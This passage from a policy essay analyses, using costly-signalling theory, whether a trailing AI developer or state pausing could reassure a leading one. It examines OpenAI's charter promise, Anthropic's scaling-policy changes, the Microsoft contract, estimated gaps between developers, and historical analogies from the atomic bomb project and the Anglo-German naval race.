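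Writing about threats in 1997, Fearon distinguished "sunk costs", which a state bears whatever it does later, from "tying hands", which harms the state only if it goes back on its word. A state that mobilizes troops pays for them immediately. A state that cares deeply about a dispute is more willing to pay, so its opponent can learn something from the expense about how much it cares.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that sunk costs are poorly suited to this, because an aggressive state gains more from a rival's trust than a restrained one does and so will always match the expense. They consider a leader reassuring the states behind it, but a trailing developer that wants the leader to slow down has the same problem.

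This conclusion depends on the bluffer wanting the slowdown more than the sincere developer does. A sincere developer terrified of extinction might value the slowdown at 10 and could prove its sincerity by giving up 9. But the leader can't see these values, and a bluffer would also claim to be terrified. A large sacrifice is therefore more convincing from people who expressed the same fear for years before they had anything to gain from it.

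A penalty can work even if it doesn't expose the bluffer. Suppose the bluffer would gain 3 from the leader's slowdown if it stayed paused. Any penalty above 5 for resuming would then make it keep its word. The leader still couldn't tell whether its rival was sincere, but it would only need to be able to prove a breach. If the leader had only a one-in-five chance of proving it, the expected penalty would be 1.8 for a penalty of 9, and the bluffer would resume.

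Signals can also be useful without being conclusive. Suppose the leader initially thinks its rival is equally likely to be sincere or bluffing. If every sincere developer would send a certain signal and a quarter of bluffers would copy it, seeing the signal should raise the leader's confidence that its rival is sincere to 80 percent. In the examples based on Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that greatly feared catastrophe needed 37 percent confidence that its rival would stay paused, and a less fearful leader needed 69 percent. The signal would meet both thresholds. A statement that every bluffer copied would leave confidence at 50 percent, which is enough only for the more fearful leader.

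Patell and Guest identify two problems that advanced AI makes worse. First, power may shift. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a state that has since gained a decisive advantage, and such a state might not care what other countries thought of it. Second, intentions may change, because new people take charge or because the same people want different things once they can have them. A trailing company could make a sincere promise and replace its chief executive a month later. Continuing contact can help with changing intentions by giving the other side fresh evidence, but a leader that has already lost its lead can do little with that evidence.

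### Taking a risk to earn trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a state can show it wants to cooperate by making a concession its rival could exploit. A state that wants to cooperate will accept some risk for the chance of a better relationship, but one that hopes to dominate its rival won't give up an advantage. The concession must be large enough that an untrustworthy state won't make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state will.

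Kydd applied this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The cut sacrificed real military strength and, together with other concessions, helped persuade Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. Some American officials still suspected that he only wanted time to rebuild a failing economy.

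Kydd's reasoning implies that a developer with no chance of winning has the strongest reason to pause, but gives up so little by pausing that the leader learns almost nothing about its intentions. A pause by a developer with a 30 percent chance of winning would be much better evidence, but that developer has far more reason to keep going. A developer that is hopelessly behind can still send a convincing signal by giving up something it would need if its chances improved, such as a long-term supply of chips.

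### *Decoding Intentions* and the delayed release of Claude

In *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the theory of costly signals to AI. They used a classification that Quek had published in 2021, which adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's:

- **Tied hands:** public commitments that are embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
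- **Sunk costs:** expenses that the sender accepts from the start, such as building test facilities.
- **Installment costs:** expenses that continue into the future, such as keeping account of how a data centre uses its chips.
- **Reducible costs:** expenses that the sender pays first and can later recover, depending on what it does, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

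For a trailing developer, how useful each kind is depends on what happens if it resumes. Patell and Guest point out that installment costs have the same weakness as sunk costs, because a bluffer will also incur them until it is ready to break its word. They think reducible costs are more promising. A state could place assets in escrow with a third party and get them back only if it kept its promise. This gives the state a material reason to comply, which reputation may not. But the assets, like a contractual penalty, would have to be worth more to the developer than overtaking the leader.

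Imbrie and colleagues also looked at what companies had done. Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, about three and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They thought that waiting until another company had a similar product showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more believable. They were less impressed by the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, which described the model's risks.

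Amodei has given a similar explanation. NDTV reported him saying in February 2026 that Anthropic feared an early release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build the systems safely. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he also said that the decision to wait lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. This is a chief executive's favourable account of his own decision, but the company probably did give up a real advantage, given how popular ChatGPT became.

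Anthropic's decision to hold back a product in 2022 is better evidence of its priorities at the time than of whether restraint slows a race. Anthropic kept developing its models, so it did not fall behind in capability, and it could reverse the decision at any time. OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway, so any relief from race pressure lasted only a few months.

The report caused a dispute at OpenAI because Toner was on its board. According to Futurism, which cites *The New York Times*, Altman reprimanded Toner in an email and said the paper put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a *New Yorker* report that Altman then set board members against one another to try to remove Toner. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within five days. The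 paper was not the only cause of the conflict, but the episode suggests that a company may treat praise for a rival's restraint as an attack, which makes restraint harder to reward with praise.

Anthropic's early caution also led some people to expect it to stay behind its rivals permanently. In a forum discussion titled *Anthropic AI made the right call*, commenters argued about whether it had broken its word by releasing Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. One commenter, summarising the evidence, wrote that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had reportedly said Amodei committed to him that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier". The commenter added that senior staff had privately given people in AI safety the impression that it would stay at or behind the frontier, although nobody could quote them.

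If Anthropic did make that promise, it was unusually similar to pausing from behind. A company that follows the leader but never passes it removes one reason for the leader to hurry. But a promise made in private conversations could not reassure the leader, which would have needed to know about it. The word "meaningfully" also has no agreed measure. The commenters could not settle whether Claude 3 Opus was a significant advance or a small one that Anthropic had marketed as significant.

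### When weakness looks like restraint

A company can describe a pause as restraint even when it had no choice but to stop, perhaps because its latest training run failed, its best researchers left or it ran out of money. Investors and employees are likely to forgive caution more readily than failure, so a struggling company has good reason to say it stopped for safety.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists questions to ask about any signal of good intentions. One is its "fakeability," or how easily someone can send the signal without doing what it stands for. Another is how the signal's meaning changes once people have an incentive to send it. If governments or the public started to reward pauses, companies would relabel ordinary delays as pauses, and the leader would learn less from each announcement.

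Suppose, for example, that one in ten trailing companies is willing to stop for safety and three in ten have to stop because they are in trouble. If both groups announce a pause for safety, only a quarter of the announcements are true.

Timing can help to separate the two. A company that announces in March that it will stop in June, and still has the money and chips to continue when June comes, has a better case than one that explains a missed release afterwards. The leader could also check whether the company is still recruiting researchers for its next model, or has turned down investment that would have paid for one. None of this proves good intentions, but it rules out some other explanations. SpaceX's leasing of chips to Anthropic would be weak evidence of restraint, because SpaceX had both technical and financial reasons for it.

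The reason for a pause matters mainly because it affects how long the pause will last. A struggling company may rejoin the race after one successful round of fundraising, whereas a company that paused while it had the means to continue has already resisted the temptation to race at least once.

A leader can also make the opposite mistake and read real restraint as weakness. It may then expect its rival to return to the race as soon as the rival recovers, and use the meantime to extend its lead.

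### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the best-known promise to fall behind on purpose. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said it would work out the details case by case, but that it would typically step aside once the other project was more likely than not to succeed within two years.

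The promise in OpenAI's charter goes further than pausing from behind, since OpenAI would help the leader as well as stop competing with it. The leader might still have up to two years to go, which is a long time when leading companies are often only months apart, and it would have time to change its plans if its closest rival withdrew. However, the same charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence on how the technology affects society. People who believe that will be slow to decide that they should give up that position.

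The promise nearly disappeared during OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a commercial subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024, it proposed turning that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and did not mention the charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, then negotiated conditions. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a lawyer in the Delaware office described the charter as one of the key concessions they had obtained. The group, which had campaigned against the original plan and includes a former OpenAI employee, concluded that OpenAI had recommitted itself to stopping and assisting.

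The agreement's wording is weaker than that. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new corporation "will publish" the charter, which the memorandum describes as the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. A court might read this as a duty to follow the charter, but the only action it plainly requires is publication. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it changes the corporation's mission, gives up control of the corporation or moves its headquarters out of California, but not before it changes the 2018 charter. *Not For Private Gain* itself notes that the promise does not legally bind the corporation because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

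In March 2026, some people argued that the trigger had been met. For that to be true, another project had to be safety-conscious, closer to AGI than OpenAI, and probably going to succeed within two years. Anthropic was the obvious candidate, since former OpenAI employees had founded it partly because of disagreements about safety. But OpenAI could dispute each point. If it thought that both companies had a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, Anthropic would be likely enough to succeed but not ahead. OpenAI could also question how safety-conscious Anthropic was, because Anthropic had just weakened its own policy on pausing.

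OpenAI showed no sign of standing aside in February 2026. That month, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted access to its models for military use, and the government labelled the company a supply chain risk. Desmarais's *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* reports that OpenAI then filled the gap by signing its own deal with the Department of War on February 28.

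On April 26, OpenAI published a new statement of principles without its earlier promise to help one leading project finish first. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That sounds more like a joint slowdown than letting someone else win. He also writes that OpenAI will resist letting a few companies hold power over superintelligence. The earlier promise fits badly with that aim, which may be one reason OpenAI dropped it. Altman doesn't give a reason, although he promises in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change.

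OpenAI has never withdrawn its promise to step aside, although its new principles leave it out. The charter was still on the company's website in June 2026 with the promise intact, the new principles don't say that they replace the charter, and the agreement with California still requires OpenAI to publish it. Desmarais therefore went a little too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Even so, a rival deciding whether to slow down would be unwise to count on the promise.

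### Who could hold OpenAI to it?

OpenAI decides for itself whether the trigger has been met. The charter names no outside judge and doesn't specify what evidence would count. Not For Private Gain asked the company to disclose how it would put the promise into practice. OpenAI's executives would have to admit that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, which may be hard after years of competing with it.

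The nonprofit appoints the corporation's board and has a legal duty to pursue its mission, so it could in principle insist on stopping. But when the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members with one exception. The nonprofit owned about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion. If stopping halved the company's value, the nonprofit would lose about $65 billion it could otherwise spend on charity. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the nonprofit to prefer speed to caution.

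The restructuring did make the promise easier to keep in one respect. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. If the board decided for safety reasons to stop competing, it could therefore defend the decision against investors who objected. The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a model's release. But neither provision requires anyone to stop competing, and the memorandum does not give the committee power to make OpenAI help a competitor.

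Outsiders have limited power to enforce the promise. A rival has no contract to enforce, but California can take disputes over the memorandum to court in San Francisco. The state would have a strong case if OpenAI deleted the charter, because the attorney general relied on OpenAI's representations in agreeing not to oppose the restructuring. Its case would be much weaker if OpenAI left the charter online and decided that no rival had met the trigger.

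Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI who invested $38 million in its early years, has already tried and failed to hold the company to its original purpose in court. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared vision by pursuing profit. In 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The lawsuit was not about the promise to stop competing, so it doesn't settle whether anyone could enforce that promise, but it does suggest that the company's early ideals are harder to enforce than a contract would be.

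Breaking the promise would therefore mainly damage OpenAI's reputation, and only if people agreed that the company had broken it. In the worked example's terms, the penalty is small and the chance of proving a breach is low. The promise may still have some influence inside the company, where employees who joined because of the charter could quote it to executives or resign. But a leading developer can't see that pressure building or know whether it would be enough.

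### Microsoft's contract

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, accepted a more binding limit. Its earlier agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. In October 2025, the two companies jointly announced that it now could. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI existed, its models would still have to stay below a computing limit, but that limit was well above what developers used for the leading models of the time.

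The old restriction on Microsoft was stronger than OpenAI's charter because it was part of a contract. OpenAI had a commercial interest in noticing a breach and could have sued over one. In return, Microsoft got the right to sell products based on OpenAI's models. A large company can evidently agree to stay out of part of the race if it gets good enough access to the leader's technology.

But the restriction protected OpenAI's business rather than the public, and it lasted only as long as both companies wanted it. They removed it in the negotiations that accompanied OpenAI's restructuring, when each wanted concessions from the other. The bet made by Schelling's buyer had a similar weakness, since the person who could collect on it could also agree to cancel it. If a trailing developer's promise is meant to protect everyone from catastrophe, the leader shouldn't be able to waive it in exchange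 for better commercial terms.

The same contract shows how hard it is to write a trigger based on AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) describes a separate provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In 2019, OpenAI wrote only that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies". A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. From October 2025, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles, the companies announced terms that no longer depended on technological progress, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead.

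Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, but accountants can check it. A panel of experts is better suited to the question and independent of both companies. OpenAI never attached either test to the promise in its charter, although that promise also depends on deciding when AGI is near. Companies are apparently willing to define AGI carefully when billions of dollars in licence fees depend on the definition. A trailing developer that wanted the leader to take its promise seriously could also use an independent panel.

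### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its models approached a new level of danger before it had adequate protections, regardless of what its competitors did, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The promise was not meant to relieve pressure on anyone else, but keeping it could have caused Anthropic to fall behind.

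Anthropic gave this up on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates measures the company expects to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic promises to stay in line with the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes goals for its safety work, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

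Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He acknowledges that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises.

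Karnofsky is right about the text, but his defence also shows how little the original promise could have reassured a rival. If a developer may drop a commitment when competitors keep racing, it can do so just when keeping the commitment would put it at a disadvantage. Anyone who had relied on the public impression rather than the escape clause would have been mistaken.

Anthropic seems to have suffered little for giving up the promise. It received criticism, but two months later Desmarais reported that investors valued the company at $800 billion, about the same as OpenAI. They may have valued it that highly for unrelated reasons, or even because the new policy made a costly pause less likely. Either way, fear of a backlash did not stop Anthropic from dropping the promise, which suggests that a public statement alone may not be enough to bind a trailing developer.

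Anthropic also controls the tests that its remaining promises depend on. It revised the policy four more times between February and July. In February, its working test for AI that dramatically accelerates research was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) had a different test, which is met if Anthropic's models could take over the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress has doubled in speed, probably because of AI. The new test is more detailed and may well be better, but a rival relying on the policy would have had to accept a new definition within five months.

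Under its charter, OpenAI should stop even if the leader promises nothing. Under its original policy, Anthropic should have stopped whether or not anyone followed, but under the present one it can wait for others to adopt the same precautions. A conditional promise is easier to believe because the company can keep it without losing its position. But if every company promises to be careful only when the others are, none of them has a reason to go first.

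A trailing company that stopped first might be able to make use of Anthropic's promise to delay development while it has a significant lead. That promise depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If Anthropic were in the lead, and the second-place company stopped and let Anthropic's inspectors confirm it, that would supply part of the evidence. It would not be enough if a third company were just as close, and Anthropic would still decide for itself whether the evidence was clear. Even so, this is a rare case of a leading developer writing down in advance that a more secure lead would cause it to slow down.

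Companies have also shown restraint without promising it. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI halted its most advanced training in August without invoking its charter. Both acted on their own safety concerns, not to give a rival more time. A leading company trying to predict what a trailing one will do might therefore learn more from how it has behaved after a dangerous incident than from its published commitments.

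## Other rivals and the leader's other reasons to hurry

A trailing developer that withdraws removes only one of the leader's rivals. Suppose company A leads, B is three months behind and C is four months behind, and A can pause until a rival catches up. If B withdraws, A can pause for four months instead of three, because C is then its nearest rival.

| Who withdraws | Nearest remaining rival | How long A can stop |
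|---|---|---|
| Nobody | B | 3 months |
| B | C | 4 months |
| C | B | 3 months |
| B and C | D | 9 months |

C's withdrawal gives A no extra time while B is still racing, but it gives A five months once B has withdrawn. If A were paying for extra time, B and C would each want to be the last to agree.

B's withdrawal could also speed C up. If C hired enough of B's researchers to work a third faster, it would make up its four-month lag in three months, and A would gain nothing from B's withdrawal.

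A leader rarely knows these gaps exactly. Suppose it wants to stop for six months and thinks each of four rivals has a 20 percent chance of overtaking it in that time, independently of the others. It then has a 41 percent chance of staying ahead. If one rival withdraws, that rises to 51 percent, which a nervous leader might still consider too low.

### How far apart the developers are

The usual estimate of the gap between the leading American companies is a "few months". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes that figure from Amodei, who has a stake in the race. Arbel and Tokson observe that the companies change places on public leaderboards every month or so, which suggests that the gap is sometimes close to zero. But leaderboards cover only models that outsiders can test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*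 reports that within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful unreleased model.

Epoch AI, a research group, has measured the gap between American and Chinese models more carefully. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, then counts the months between an American model reaching a given level and the first Chinese model matching it. In January 2026 it put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In October 2025 it used the same scale to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, and found that the open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. The open-weight group included American models, such as Meta's Llama, so the two averages don't conflict.

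Both estimates were made before AI began to contribute much more to building its successors, a speed-up that Amodei dates to about the summer of 2026. A faster pace changes how much safety a gap provides. If the leader and a rival three months behind both doubled their speed, the rival could reach the leader's present level in six weeks. If only the leader doubled its speed, then within three months its lead would grow from three months to six, measured at the rival's pace. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a speed-up would give anyone a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power.

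A lag in months also doesn't measure what a rival state can do. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories, vehicles and government offices. A state that gave up its most advanced training runs might therefore keep most of the abilities its rival feared.

On these figures, the arithmetic is similar for countries and companies. If the nearest American rival is three months behind and the nearest Chinese one is seven, a Chinese withdrawal alone gives the leading American company no extra time. A withdrawal would help if the American companies first agreed to slow down together. Bauschard reports that Amodei makes a similar assumption when he argues that democracies can slow AI development by no more than the lead American companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

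An open-weight model complicates any withdrawal. Its developer can stop work, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep improving it.

### How followers catch up

Followers move quickly partly because the leader has already found out what works. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Even if a company keeps its methods secret, releasing a product reveals something about what works. Arbel and Tokson argue that OpenAI's o1 showed that letting a model reason at length before answering works at scale, so competitors such as DeepSeek knew where to put their effort.

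A follower can also train its model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate, from using its models, according to Chhabra (2025), who represented Anthropic before a Senate committee. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei has since called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Companies also hire one another's researchers, and Arbel and Tokson expect a serious race between the two countries to involve spying.

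Chips are much harder to copy. Chhabra told the senators that, of the factors the United States could control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools mattered most to whether China closed the gap. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in developing frontier models. The company benefits from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but Arbel and Tokson, who have no such interest, also think that leads based on industrial capacity can last. They cite stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, two fields in which the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They add that o1 weakened the American advantage in AI by moving the contest towards better methods, where Chinese companies could compete.

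A trailing developer that stops its research but keeps its chips hasn't fallen behind as far as it seems. If it pauses for a year while others publish, hire and release products, it can skip much of the work when it returns. Giving up chips would set it back more. A leader that stops gives its followers less to copy. They might reach its present level on schedule but then take longer to pass it, because they would have to make the next discoveries themselves.

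### Would a leader with no close rival slow down?

A leader with extra time will use it only if it wants to. The six-week pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 gives some idea of what one leading company wants. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. If its nearest rival was three months behind, Anthropic delayed one important stage of its work for half that time while much of its other research continued. Apparently, its nearest rival wasn't the only reason it didn't delay longer. But Amodei said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, and a company unsure of the size of its lead would be sensible not to use all of it.

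A second measure in the same announcement gives a better clue. Amodei recommended that every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, while Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly indicates how much more caution Amodei favours when every company has to show it, but not how much of that difference comes from fear of a particular rival. The Straits Times also blames investors, and an industry-wide rule would reassure them too, since no company would fall behind by obeying it.

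Money also gives the leader a reason to hurry. In a January essay that Quartz discussed, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but says it "clearly takes a back seat" to his commercial ambitions. In September, Karpf noted, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The company listed in November. Its shares were up about 8 percent early on the day it announced the pretraining delay, so its new shareholders didn't obviously object, though many things move a share price in a day.

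Some of this commercial pressure is itself race pressure. Arbel and Tokson cite the argument that customers treat models as interchangeable and switch between them based on cost and convenience. A leader with such customers has to keep improving to retain them, and will feel safer if a competitor leaves. But customers will also pay for a model that can do work no earlier model could, even if no competitor is close behind. A long pause would also worry politicians, even if China had dropped out, because roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

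**A leader may also hurry because it believes AI will do good.** Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes this sees harm in every month of delay, and a rival's withdrawal doesn't reduce that harm. The withdrawal might even persuade the leader that the danger had passed and that it could now go ahead with developing the cures.

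**A leader may believe that it is the right company to lead.** If it values the influence that comes with leading, it may want to stay in front even when nobody is pressing it. Anthropic calls its approach a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to adopt them. Amodei says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He admits there is a tension, because the leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

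He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses this admission to argue that if a company can set an example from second place, racing to the front isn't worth it, since it encourages others to race too. This is one of the better arguments for a safety-minded company to let itself fall behind, because it doesn't depend on the leader slowing down, though it does depend on people still listening to the company in second place.

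### What the companies said they needed

The companies' own proposals in 2026 hardly mention one developer dropping out. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which eventually had more than 1,300 signatures, asked for tools to slow AI development, but only in case they became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement says that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that the tools should come from work led by the United States government alongside other companies (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In response to the letter, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify them.

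Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to the first. He wrote that some parts of the second would need government support because of legal obstacles (competition law is the obvious one). He also wanted companies to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which means they would all slow down but keep their relative positions.

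By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed the idea, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down two days earlier. Until somebody writes the rules, a company gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down.

In November Amodei proposed legislation to do that, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. For the speed limit, he suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

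These proposals would make a trailing company's withdrawal less important, because under a binding speed limit the leader wouldn't have to wonder whether its nearest competitor had stopped. The rules wouldn't bind China, though, so a Chinese withdrawal could matter most. In the week GPT-6 Astra came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China did pause, and could prove it, Bessent's stated reason for not pausing would no longer hold. That might have a larger political effect than the gap in months suggests.

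China showed no interest in this role. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the opposite complaint, that the plan helps Beijing. A more worrying objection is that a lead that gives American companies time to be careful could also push China to act quickly. Bauschard cites a warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the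 American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Some critics think Amodei asked for too much trust, while others think he asked for too little restraint. Karpf thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what he wants the law to require. He also doubts that evaluators will stay independent, because he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn.

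Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. He calculates that if an AI nobody can control is six model generations away, a 14-day wait for each generation would delay it by only 84 days. Supporters of his position, called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), want both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading companies, to stop. The moral argument, that nobody should help build something likely to destroy the world, applies equally to a company in fifth place. But the practical effect would be much larger if a leader stopped, because its progress would no longer push the others to go faster.

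At least one employee, Jacob Coxon, has applied the argument to himself. He left Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". A researcher can leave without the board's approval, though one departure is a very small handicap.

### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

Two earlier races show what a leader did when its main rival was no longer a threat. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists, several of them refugees from Europe, feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944 the Allied intelligence mission Alsos, whose scientific head was the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, captured the papers of a leading German nuclear scientist in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The historian Mark Walker traces this to early 1942, when the German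 army concluded that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war.

The Americans did not slow down. They tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after the German surrender. No other rival was close. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, had thought the Soviets might need 20 years.

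By then the project had other purposes. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, before the Strasbourg discovery, that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves said after the war that he had regarded the Soviet Union as the real enemy almost from the day he took charge. The project would also cost about $2 billion, and officials worried about explaining that to Congress if it produced nothing. The historian Barton Bernstein has argued that Truman inherited an assumption that the United States would use the bomb once it was ready, and saw no reason to question it.

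Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos because Germany was out of the race. He wrote in 1985 that the colleagues he talked to stayed mostly out of scientific curiosity. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. AI researchers might well also cite curiosity and fear for their careers.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. Germany didn't stop in order to reassure anyone, and it kept its lack of progress secret, so for two years the Americans were racing a rival that had largely given up. Most people on the project knew nothing of the Strasbourg papers, so they had no new reason to reconsider. More importantly, American leaders saw little to gain from delay. They expected a bomb to shorten the war, and the physicists had satisfied themselves that a test would not set fire to the atmosphere. A leading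 AI developer that thinks its product might kill everyone has a motive for delay that Groves lacked. The case does show that fear of a rival can start a project that other motives then keep going.

### The naval race after Germany gave ground

Britain and Germany competed from the late 1890s to build battleships, and from 1906 to build dreadnoughts, a faster and more heavily armed type that made older ones obsolete. This was much easier to watch than the race for the bomb, because parliaments voted the money in public and a battleship takes years to build. At the height of the race, Germany started four large warships a year. From 1912 it started only two or three a year and spent heavily on its army instead. In February 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, the architect of the German fleet, told a Reichstag committee that he could accept 16 British battleships for every ten German ones. Historians commonly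 hold that Britain had won the race by then.

Germany slowed its naval building mainly because it feared France and Russia on land and was short of money. It had not given up on the fleet, and a 1912 law still added ships to its programme. The slowdown was partial, and Germany could have reversed it.

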